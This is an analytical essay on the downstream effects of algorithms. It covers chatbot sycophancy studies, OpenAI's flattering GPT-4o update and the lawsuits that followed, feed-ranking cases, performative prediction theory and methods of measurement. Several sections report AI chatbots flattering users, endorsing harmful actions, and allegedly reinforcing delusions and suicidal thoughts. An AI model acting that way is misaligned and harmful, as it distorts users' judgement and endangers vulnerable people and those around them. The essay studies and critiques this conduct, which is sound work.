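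The researchers used three sets of text. The first contained requests for everyday advice, where people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of cases and the models endorsed it far more often. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. In the third set, people described harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

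The study's headline figure is that the models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps. For everyday advice the gap was 48 points, which would mean the models endorsed the user about 87 per cent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most people would have blamed them, and read a response that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds of messages with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not to. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

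| Effect of the flattering response | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages are changes in average ratings on a seven-point scale. In the live chat, participants' belief that they had been right rose by about one point, and their willingness to make amends fell by half a point. These effects are noticeable for one short conversation, though the study did not test whether they lasted. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. 75 per cent of those who had received the critical response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received the flattering one.

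The missing apology is a third-order consequence, because its cost falls on a friend or partner who may never have used a chatbot.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering responses. They rated them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13 per cent more inclined to consult it again. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues recorded only what people intended to do, but OpenAI's A/B test of HH recorded whether users came back and found the same preference, which makes both results more convincing. OpenAI did not measure how the flattery affected users' judgement.

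Two variations in the first two experiments suggest that simple remedies would fail. Changing a response's tone from warm and humanlike to neutral and machinelike did not change its effect on people's judgement. Telling people that a response came from an AI system made them trust it less, but the response influenced them just as much. If this holds for ChatGPT, making it sound colder would not solve the problem if it still took the user's side.

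The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. The researchers compared support with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They found that readers often took responses meant to be neutral as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. The participants were all in the United States, and people elsewhere may react differently to praise and blame.

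### Attachment and the pressure to grow

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the organisation Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns developing over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 responded much better to simulated crises, but less well to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

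These comparisons tested how the models handle illness and distress. They did not measure everyday flattery, such as how often GPT-5 sides with someone who is plainly in the wrong, and they did not include the models OpenAI has released since. Cheng and colleagues' tests could measure flattery in GPT-5 and later models, because anyone can give a model the same 2,000 forum posts and count how often it sides with the author.

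Many users found GPT-5 cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. In October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality for it, and Altman planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

In the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red", delaying work on advertising and autonomous agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

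Training on user feedback had been too successful for OpenAI to give up. An article on Low's blog (2025), apparently reposted from the Wall Street Journal, quotes someone who worked on GPT-4o calling the resulting rise in daily users "a 'wow' bump". According to the article, Altman thought that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now benefit from the increase in use. That may be possible if the feedback also rewards qualities such as clarity and usefulness. But if much of the increase came from flattery, removing the flattery will also remove that part of the increase.

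OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but The Times had put that number in the hundreds of millions, so the true figure may be several times higher. Some of these people protested that newer models lacked its warmth. One compared how different models say "I love you" and wrote, "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

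This attachment limits what the controller can undo. OpenAI reversed the HH update in a day because hardly anyone had grown fond of it yet. The company lost goodwill when it replaced a model that people had relied on for months, and its leaders then felt pressure to restore some of what they had removed. However, the protesters may be a small and unusually committed group, and some probably valued GPT-4o for reasons other than its flattery.

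### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed that November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that these suits accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The accusation concerns the whole model, not only the April 2025 update.

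In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together 12 cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

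The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, strict product liability would not apply. Under that rule, a maker can be responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The families also accuse OpenAI of negligence.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and continued the conversation after he expressed suicidal thoughts. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reports his father's claim that the chatbot led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The conversations about suicide took place in March and April, after the date OpenAI had set for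 GPT-4o's retirement, so if the allegations are true, the danger did not end with that model.

In another case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should not proceed because the family had filed a similar one in state court. A federal judge rejected that argument in April 2026 and let the case continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Neither this ruling nor the order that grouped the San Francisco cases decided whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

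State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. Earlier suits made similar accusations against social media companies. California's attorney general filed a separate suit in November over OpenAI's safety claims and the risks of its models (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

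The claim of manipulation goes further than the public evidence about April 2025. OpenAI's account and the Times investigation both describe managers who trusted a favourable test over their own specialists, and neither shows that anyone intended the model to flatter people. The states would have a stronger case about the later period, when OpenAI knew that GG was too sycophantic and kept it. The plaintiffs may also obtain the messages from Model Behavior's Slack channel, which could show how clearly the team had identified the problem before the launch.

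## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, a controller used an algorithm for a limited purpose, and the people, businesses or software around it adapted. The cases differ in how well researchers have traced the results and in how much the controller knew. An effect is unforeseen if nobody predicted it. It is discounted if people inside the organisation predicted it but others decided something else mattered more. It is tolerated if the controller knew about it and left it in place.

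| Case | What the controller wanted | What it measured | Who or what adapted | Causal evidence | What the controller knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime reminders on a Chinese video app | Good publicity and a test of a small ranking change | Time on the app, videos recommended and watched | Probably the recommendation algorithm, possibly users' habits | Strong that late-night use rose, weak on why | Apparently unforeseen |
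| Facebook's 2018 ranking | More interaction between users | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | Publishers and political parties | Moderate that it rewarded anger, weak that parties changed their policies | Parties' response probably unforeseen at launch, discounted or tolerated after April 2019 |
| Facebook in Myanmar | More users | Number of users, engagement | The army and nationalist groups | Strong that the army spread propaganda on Facebook, weak on what the ranking added | Many warnings, so discounted or tolerated |
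| YouTube's recommendations | Satisfied viewers and more viewing | Watch time, later also surveys | Viewers, perhaps video makers | Good evidence against mass radicalisation since 2019, thinner for earlier years | Spread of misinformation apparently unforeseen in 2012, reduced in 2019 |
| X's feed | More engagement | Replies, likes and other actions | Users, who followed new accounts | Fairly strong that switching it on shifted opinions, weak on how | Shift in opinions apparently unforeseen, angry replies possibly tolerated |
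| Pricing software at German petrol stations | More profit at one station | Sales, costs and rivals' prices | The rival station's software | Moderate, because researchers had to infer who used it | Unclear, though legal scholars had warned of it |
| The GPT-4o update | A chatbot that people liked and came back to | Thumbs up and down, return visits | The model in training, then users who grew attached | Strong that flattery sways users, weak that it caused mental health crises | Flattery discounted at launch, then tolerated in the restored version |

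The last column depends partly on which companies' internal discussions have become public. Leaks, interviews and lawsuits have revealed what staff at Facebook and OpenAI told each other, but nobody has published the internal messages of the Chinese platform or of a German petrol brand, so "unforeseen" may only mean that no warning has come to light.

The evidence tends to be strongest where the harm was mildest. Researchers can randomly assign people a reminder or a feed and compare the groups. They cannot do this with a military campaign, and illness after months of talking to a chatbot may be too rare for an ordinary trial to detect. The evidence about Facebook's ranking in Myanmar is therefore weak partly because the question is hard to study. There is better reason to doubt that YouTube caused mass radicalisation, because several teams looked for it with methods that could have found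 it.

The petrol stations fit the general argument least well. Their owners wanted profit and could measure it, so they did not need a proxy. Each owner also controlled only a station or a chain, not a service with millions of users. No single owner controlled the effect, because it required two controllers.

Seven cases can't show how common such effects are. Most of the cases attracted attention because something seemed to have gone wrong. Large platforms change their algorithms constantly, and outsiders never study most of these changes.

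### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy with statistics and economic theory alone, because people would act on any forecast that carried enough authority. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster could in principle allow for this reaction. They showed that if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after people have reacted to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction* and note that machine learning theory long assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data.

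Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. In their framework, each model produces its own data once it is in use, and engineers then retrain on those data:

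next model = the model with the smallest error on the data that the current model produced

Suppose people would watch an average of 10 minutes of cookery videos a day if an app did not recommend any. The more cookery the app expects them to watch, the more it recommends, and each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing:

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × prediction

The app first predicts 0. After each round, its engineers retrain the model, which then predicts the outcome just observed.

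| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| After many rounds | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The error halves in every round, while viewing rises to twice what it would have been without the model. A controller who tracks only the error sees the model keep getting more accurate. The original 10 minutes appears only in the first round's data, which engineers may discard as out of date.

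Perdomo and colleagues call the final model performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is well behaved and people do not react too strongly. In the example, each predicted minute must add less than one minute of viewing. If it added 1.5 minutes, the predictions would be 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that many algorithms that update continually also converge to stability. The proof covers any algorithm whose average error, over time, becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model.

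Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A different model might still do better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the largest error once deployed.

A company can also make its predictions more accurate by making people more predictable. Suppose an app predicts how likely people are to watch a suggested video. If it predicted 50 per cent for everyone, one group would watch 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. Raising or lowering a prediction by 10 points moves actual viewing 2 points in the same direction. By a formula from Perdomo and colleagues, retraining settles on predictions of 75 and 25 per cent, which match actual viewing. Yet the app's average squared error would be slightly smaller if it predicted 83 and 17 per cent. These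 predictions would be too extreme, because actual viewing would be about 77 and 23 per cent. But they would push the groups further apart, and people who nearly always watch or nearly always decline are easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which means fitting existing behaviour, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that suits the model. In this example, a company that only retrains moves the first group from 70 to 75 per cent, although nobody there is trying to change what people watch.

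A model's growing accuracy can also hide harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) explain in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict six-month survival, then stops treating patients with a poor prognosis, who have fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. Survival in this group might fall from 40 to 20 per cent, while survival among patients with slow-growing tumours stays at 70 per cent. The model separates the two groups better than before because the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

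A beneficial model can look less accurate once people act on its predictions. If doctors use a model to find and treat people at high risk of a heart attack, they will prevent some of the heart attacks it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that accuracy after deployment is not enough to tell whether a model helps patients.

The basic theory fits a feed that learns from viewing that it has encouraged. It also covers people who change their behaviour to get a better score, as publishers did on Facebook. But it assumes that the same model always produces the same behaviour, whatever people have experienced. On X, switching the algorithm off did not undo the change in opinions that followed from switching it on, so a user's history seems to matter. The theory also assumes a single controller, so it does not describe two petrol stations whose programs react to each other.

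### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum, over all possible changes f, of (1 ÷ n) × the sum over all users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here n is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what that user would do if the company made change f. E is the expected value, which averages over chance. An investigator chooses the group of users, the behaviour, the distance measure and the changes to consider.

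An invented example with three users shows how the measure works. The numbers are minutes of political videos watched per day.

| User | Now | After change A | After change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Average viewing | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Average distance from now | | 6.7 | 5 |

If A and B are the only possible changes, performative power is 6.7 minutes. It comes from change A, which leaves average viewing at 20 minutes. An A/B test that compared only the averages would show no effect of A, even though it doubled Ana's viewing and halved Ben's. A difference between averages therefore gives only a lower bound on performative power.

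The formula has no term for what the company wants, knows or expects, so, as Hardt and colleagues point out, an investigator doesn't need to know the company's goal or whether the company achieves it. If the trial of bedtime reminders estimated the effect correctly, its result is a lower bound on the Chinese platform's power over late-night use. The bound would be the same whether the platform meant to send people to bed or keep them awake.

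The measure also does not distinguish good effects from bad ones, because it captures the size of a change but not its direction. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a potential for harm and write that any claim of actual harm needs further argument. Power over one kind of behaviour does not necessarily extend to another. In the experiments on a copy of YouTube, slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose but barely changed their opinions.

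In the researchers' theoretical model, power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person. It falls when people have alternatives, and two competing firms with interchangeable services can have none. This need not hold when competitors use programs that learn from each other, as the petrol stations show. An investigator who measured each station owner's power separately could find little, because margins rose only when rivals adopted the software too.

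### Measuring the power of a search engine

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own comparison shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how much traffic Google could redirect by rearranging its results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this effect without Google's cooperation.

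Researchers built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. They collected nearly 57,000 clicks from 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024 and analysed about 45,600 of them, almost all on Google.

The result that Google ranked first received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place but 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half of its clicks when it moved down two places. On searches where Google displayed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes together reduced its clicks by an estimated 66 per cent.

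The researchers then estimated how much of a shopping site's total traffic Google could redirect. They assumed that 80 per cent of the site's visitors came from Google, that 70 per cent of those visitors came while the site ranked first or second, and that a change like the one above would cost it about 53 per cent of those clicks:

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not represent all Google users. The figures for Bing come from only about 600 searches. A similar effect in the Commission's own data for Britain makes the main result more credible.

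The study also measured only people's immediate clicks. It assumed that rearranging one page of results would not affect a person's later searches, and website owners had no reason to react to a test on 85 people. The 30 per cent figure therefore measures a first-order consequence. If Google made the same change for everyone, shopping sites might buy more advertising or close.

### Foresight or incentives

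One could object that better forecasting would not have helped in the cases where staff warned of an effect. On this view, if a company knew what might happen and went ahead, the fault lay with its incentives and the people who made the decision, not with its foresight.

Facebook's conduct after April 2019 strongly supports this, because its researchers had reported what parties were doing and other staff had proposed specific changes. Its later treatment of posts that were "bad for the world" is an even clearer example, because the company had measured both sides of the trade-off. In Myanmar, local organisations spent years warning Facebook of the danger. OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o that its chief executive had publicly called too sycophantic.

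The bedtime reminders do not support the objection, since nobody is known to have predicted that they would keep people awake. YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 does not support it either, since the change seemed harmless even to an engineer who later became a critic. X's staff could see angry replies in their data, but there is no public evidence that they knew the feed was changing political opinions. The objection is partly right about the petrol stations. No one has shown that their owners ignored a warning, but an owner who foresaw the effect would still have had every reason to buy the software.

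Managers who had been warned also did not necessarily know what would happen. The early warnings at Facebook and OpenAI were about a general danger, not the particular effects that followed. Other warnings, such as those about mass radicalisation on YouTube, have turned out to be mostly wrong. After a disaster, journalists and lawyers search a company's files for the warnings that came true, but its managers had to judge all the warnings before they knew the outcome.

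Managers' own forecasts can be just as poor. Facebook hesitated to devalue the angry reaction, but doing so apparently cost it no activity.

Foresight and incentives are hard to separate because companies decide what to measure. A manager at OpenAI could call it prudent to trust the test results, but the results were one-sided because the company had built a test for popularity and none for flattery. Merton listed ignorance and immediate interest as separate causes of unforeseen consequences, but in a company, an immediate interest can produce the ignorance.

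The objection therefore holds for Facebook after April 2019, for Myanmar and for OpenAI's decision to keep the earlier model, and partly for the launch of the update. In those cases, the controllers' power had effects that they did not intend but sometimes knew about. The stronger claim, that controllers could not have known, is true of fewer cases than the phrase "unintended consequences" suggests.

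### Responsibility for harm that someone foresaw

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Controllers usually have enough control over their algorithms, even if they can't control how people react. Most disputes are therefore about what the controllers knew and what they should have known.

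The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, addresses harm that someone foresees but does not intend. In a standard example, one bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy, while another attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. The doctrine may permit the second attack but forbids the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four conditions for causing such harm:

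- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The harm is not the means of achieving the good effect.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Many philosophers add that the person must try to reduce the harm. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that this includes accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. Saying that the harm was foreseen but not intended is therefore not a defence by itself.

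Facebook's ranking change meets the first condition and probably the second. The third is harder to apply. Facebook wanted more comments, and angry comments counted towards its target, so the anger was arguably part of the means. The more extreme policies that parties said they adopted are easier to describe as a side effect, because Facebook gained nothing from them. Philosophers have not agreed on how to separate a means from a closely related harm, a difficulty they call the problem of closeness.

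Facebook's later conduct conflicts most clearly with Walzer's requirement. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly would not extend a fix if it materially reduced the interaction metric, whereas Walzer would require the company to accept some loss. How much loss depends on how serious and likely the harm was, but Facebook had measured comments far more carefully than damage to politics.

Philosophers developed the doctrine mainly for grave harms such as killing, so it may be too strict for a noisier feed or a more negative campaign. The harm in Myanmar was grave, but soldiers did the killing, and Facebook's main failure was not stopping others from using its service for incitement. The doctrine does not settle how causing harm differs from allowing it.

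People's judgements about intention can also be unreliable. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. This is a reason for caution when states accuse OpenAI of manipulating its users. The deaths in the lawsuits are terrible, but their severity is not evidence of what the company intended.

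### Responsibility for harm that nobody foresaw

A controller that did not foresee a harm may still have been negligent. The philosophical essay *Negligence* describes negligent wrongdoing as wrongdoing that the person neither intends nor foresees, at least not as wrong. Shiffrin (2016), in *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, argues that lawyers and philosophers regularly understate the importance of negligence, partly because many regard it as much less serious than malice. That attitude favours companies that say they did not foresee the harm.

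Sceptics doubt that people can be to blame for a risk they did not notice. One reply, described in a review in the law journal Jotwell, traces the blame to an earlier choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility. For example, a driver who falls asleep cannot brake, but may still be to blame for a crash because they chose to set out tired.

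Tracing fits Facebook in Myanmar well. The company could not have known what most posts there said, but only because it had chosen to serve the country with so few reviewers who could read Burmese.

*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) sets out two views of when people are to blame for not knowing something. Under volitionism, they are to blame only if they were aware that they should have found out more, while under attributionism, they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

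The two views lead to different questions about OpenAI's launch. A volitionist would ask whether the managers realised they needed a test for flattery. Their own specialists were uneasy, which suggests the managers had reason to look further, but what they understood is still in dispute. An attributionist would ask why the company measured return visits but had no test for flattery, although a competitor had one. OpenAI may have lacked concern, or it may have believed its other safety tests were enough.

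Both views were developed mainly with individuals in mind, but knowledge in a company is spread among many people. The employee who notices a problem may have no authority to stop a launch, and the manager who has the authority may see only a summary. Even if every employee has a reasonable excuse, the company can be at fault for the way it passes on warnings. Mukherji (2025) examines negligence at this level in *The moral status of institutional negligence*.

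The bedtime reminders are the most likely to have been an innocent mistake, because there was little reason to expect that advice to go to sleep would increase late-night viewing. In the petrol station case, an owner who buys pricing software may know too little to foresee higher margins, and can't produce them unless the rival uses pricing software too. Drivers can therefore pay more without either owner having done anything clearly wrong. If both stations use the same product, its developer is better placed to notice the effect. If they use different products, perhaps only a competition authority can see enough of the market to notice it.

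## How downstream effects can be measured

Whether a company should have known about a harm depends partly on what its tests could have revealed. The A/B tests that companies use to decide on launches usually run for one or two weeks and count things such as clicks and views, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. These tests miss slow effects and unrecorded outcomes. They also suffer from interference, where treating some people changes outcomes for others, so simply comparing the treated and untreated groups is misleading.

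### Why a test and a launch can disagree

Suppose a video app tests a new ranking on 1 per cent of its viewers, and the ranking doubles their views of quarrelsome videos. A creator whose quarrelsome video used to get 10,000 views now gets 10,100, because only the views from people in the test double. Few creators would change what they make for 100 extra views. Once everyone has the new ranking, the same video gets 20,000 views, and more creators start making quarrelsome videos.

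The table continues this invented example. It assumes that viewers enjoy a few quarrels but tire of many.

| | Old ranking for everyone | New ranking, 1% test | New ranking for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelsome share of videos made | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Quarrelsome share of the feed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Minutes watched per day | 60 | 62 | 55 |

The test shows a gain of 2 minutes, but the launch causes a loss of 5. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the error as

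bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

Here the bias is 2 − (−5), or 7 minutes. A longer test would not remove it, because creators would still have no reason to adapt.

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, saw the opposite error there. A new format for the thumbnails that advertise content had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but the company's metrics improved afterwards. Creators had redesigned their images to suit the format, which may explain the improvement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper gives no figures and other changes around the launch could also have raised the metrics.

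Experiments that switch a ranking off for a few users don't show how creators would adapt if it were switched off for everyone. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a blog post by a former social media employee, describes a company that ran such an experiment and found that the test users spent less time on the platform. The employee objects that creators had spent years posting large amounts of mediocre material because the ranking would hide most of it. Without ranking, the test users got all of it, but creators might never have made so much for a chronological feed.

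A long-running Twitter experiment suggested that algorithmic ranking gave politicians more reach than a chronological feed did. Dean Eckles, an MIT researcher who had worked for Facebook and advised Twitter, discussed the experiment in testimony to the US Senate, *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking* (2021). He said the result might disappear or reverse if everyone had a chronological feed, because politicians would change how they post.

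One inexpensive check is to enlarge the treated group in stages and see whether the effect changes. Zheng and Zhao recommend a stage in which half of users have the new version. In the video example, a quarrelsome video would then get 15,000 views, enough to tempt some creators. But half of all users would receive the change before the company knows whether it is safe. Zheng and Zhao also suggest training a separate model on each group's data, so that neither version learns from the other's users, but this can be too expensive for a large platform.

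### Holdouts

A holdout is a group of users from whom a company withholds a change for months or years to measure its long-run effect. Facebook removed many of its quality adjustments, such as those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. A manager with only the first result would have concluded that the adjustments reduced engagement.

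YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above the holdout group's.

Long holdouts require engineers to keep an old system running and can leave people with a worse product for years. They also require patience from managers. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for about four and a half years, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that it is hard to persuade someone to accept worse metrics now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

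A launch affects even the people in a long holdout. In the video example, they keep the old ranking but choose from the new supply of videos. Quarrelsome videos come to make up 20 per cent of their feeds, and they watch for 62 minutes. Everyone else watches for 55 minutes, so comparing the two groups gives a loss of 7 minutes, which overstates the actual loss of 5.

### Randomising regions and networks

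A company can reduce this problem by changing the algorithm for everyone in some regions and no one in others. If creators and viewers mostly live in the same region, the creators have a reason to adapt, and the comparison includes their response.

*Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes how Facebook tested promoting job advertisements that had few applicants. Staff began with an ordinary user test that counted applications to jobs that had none. The test exaggerated the effect because treated and untreated users were competing for the same jobs. Suppose ten jobs have no applicants, and each group would normally be first to apply for five. If the promotion helps treated users apply first for eight, only two remain for untreated users. The treated group then has eight first applications and the untreated group has two, but the total is still ten.

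The team therefore randomised commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. This let it measure directly, for the first time, how the change affected employers and their job listings. The results are less precise, because a company has far fewer regions than users, and a local strike or factory closure can distort them. The method also works poorly for videos or political posts that circulate nationally.

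Where geography doesn't separate people, a company can randomise clusters of connected users. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) used such clusters to test a feed that gave extra weight to posts whose creators were likely to be encouraged by a response. It found that the change increased the number of creators who kept posting by 5.26 per cent. The clusters partly overlapped, so some people in the comparison group probably received the treatment too, and the true effect may be larger.

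### Experiments on creators

Most tests randomise viewers, which is easy but unsuitable for studying creators, because a creator's audience usually includes people from both the treatment and control groups. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) argues that platforms need to measure effects on both viewers and creators, but that experiments on creators are much harder to design.

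One solution is to split both creators and viewers into treated and untreated groups. In the experiments that *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes, viewers receive items only from creators in the same group. The platform can then compare how many creators in each group are active each day. But each viewer has fewer items available than after a full launch, so the feed in the test may be worse than the real one.

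A platform that promotes creators' posts can also randomise only the creators. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains why randomising viewers fails here. Each creator has a limited promotion budget, so using it on treated viewers leaves less for untreated ones. Randomising creators avoids this problem, but promoted creators may still take places in the feed from creators in the comparison group.

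These experiments mostly measure how much creators post rather than what they post. To detect what parties described to Facebook in 2019, a platform would also have to measure the tone of each group's posts over several months. Keeping the groups from influencing each other would be difficult, because rival parties address the same voters and copy each other's tactics.

### Surveys and tests that can block a launch

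Surveys can measure things that behavioural data do not, such as whether someone regrets watching a video. They also include less active users. *Suggested for You* (Bundtzen, 2022) cites a study of large American Facebook pages and public groups in which 1 per cent of accounts produced 35 per cent of the interactions. A survey of randomly chosen users gives those accounts no extra influence, as long as enough other users respond.

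Facebook tested whether its 2018 ranking change improved well-being, the benefit Mark Zuckerberg had emphasised. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company surveyed 100,000 people, compared them with a six-month holdout group and found no difference in general well-being. The survey could not have shown how publishers and political parties were responding to the change.

Narrow questions are more likely than broad ones to detect a change. Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had encountered bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week. In 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though no less common. One company at the workshop said it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers, but that improving their general well-being was much harder.

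The wording of a survey question affects the answers, and companies can exploit this. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing questions this way may be a sensible check on a measure, but it also lets a company keep trying questions until users appear to support a decision it has already made.

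A developer can directly test how a new version of a chatbot behaves before anyone uses it. Suppose the old model sided with the blamed author in 50 per cent of Cheng and colleagues' 2,000 forum posts, and the new one in 55 per cent. The difference would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Such a test is inexpensive and takes hours instead of months.

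Testing a model's behaviour before launch protects users only if a bad result can stop the launch. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. But a test for flattery will not reveal a fault nobody has thought of. Developers may also train a model until it passes the test without fixing how it behaves in long, personal conversations.

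### Re-ranking feeds from outside

Independent researchers usually can't change a platform's algorithm, but they can re-rank a feed with a browser extension, much as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rearranged Google's search results. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to intercept the posts a platform sends and rescore them. Participants keep their own accounts and friends, so the setting is more realistic than an imitation feed.

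*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to study hostile political posts on X. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the ten-day study. The extension left everyone's feed unaltered for the first three days.

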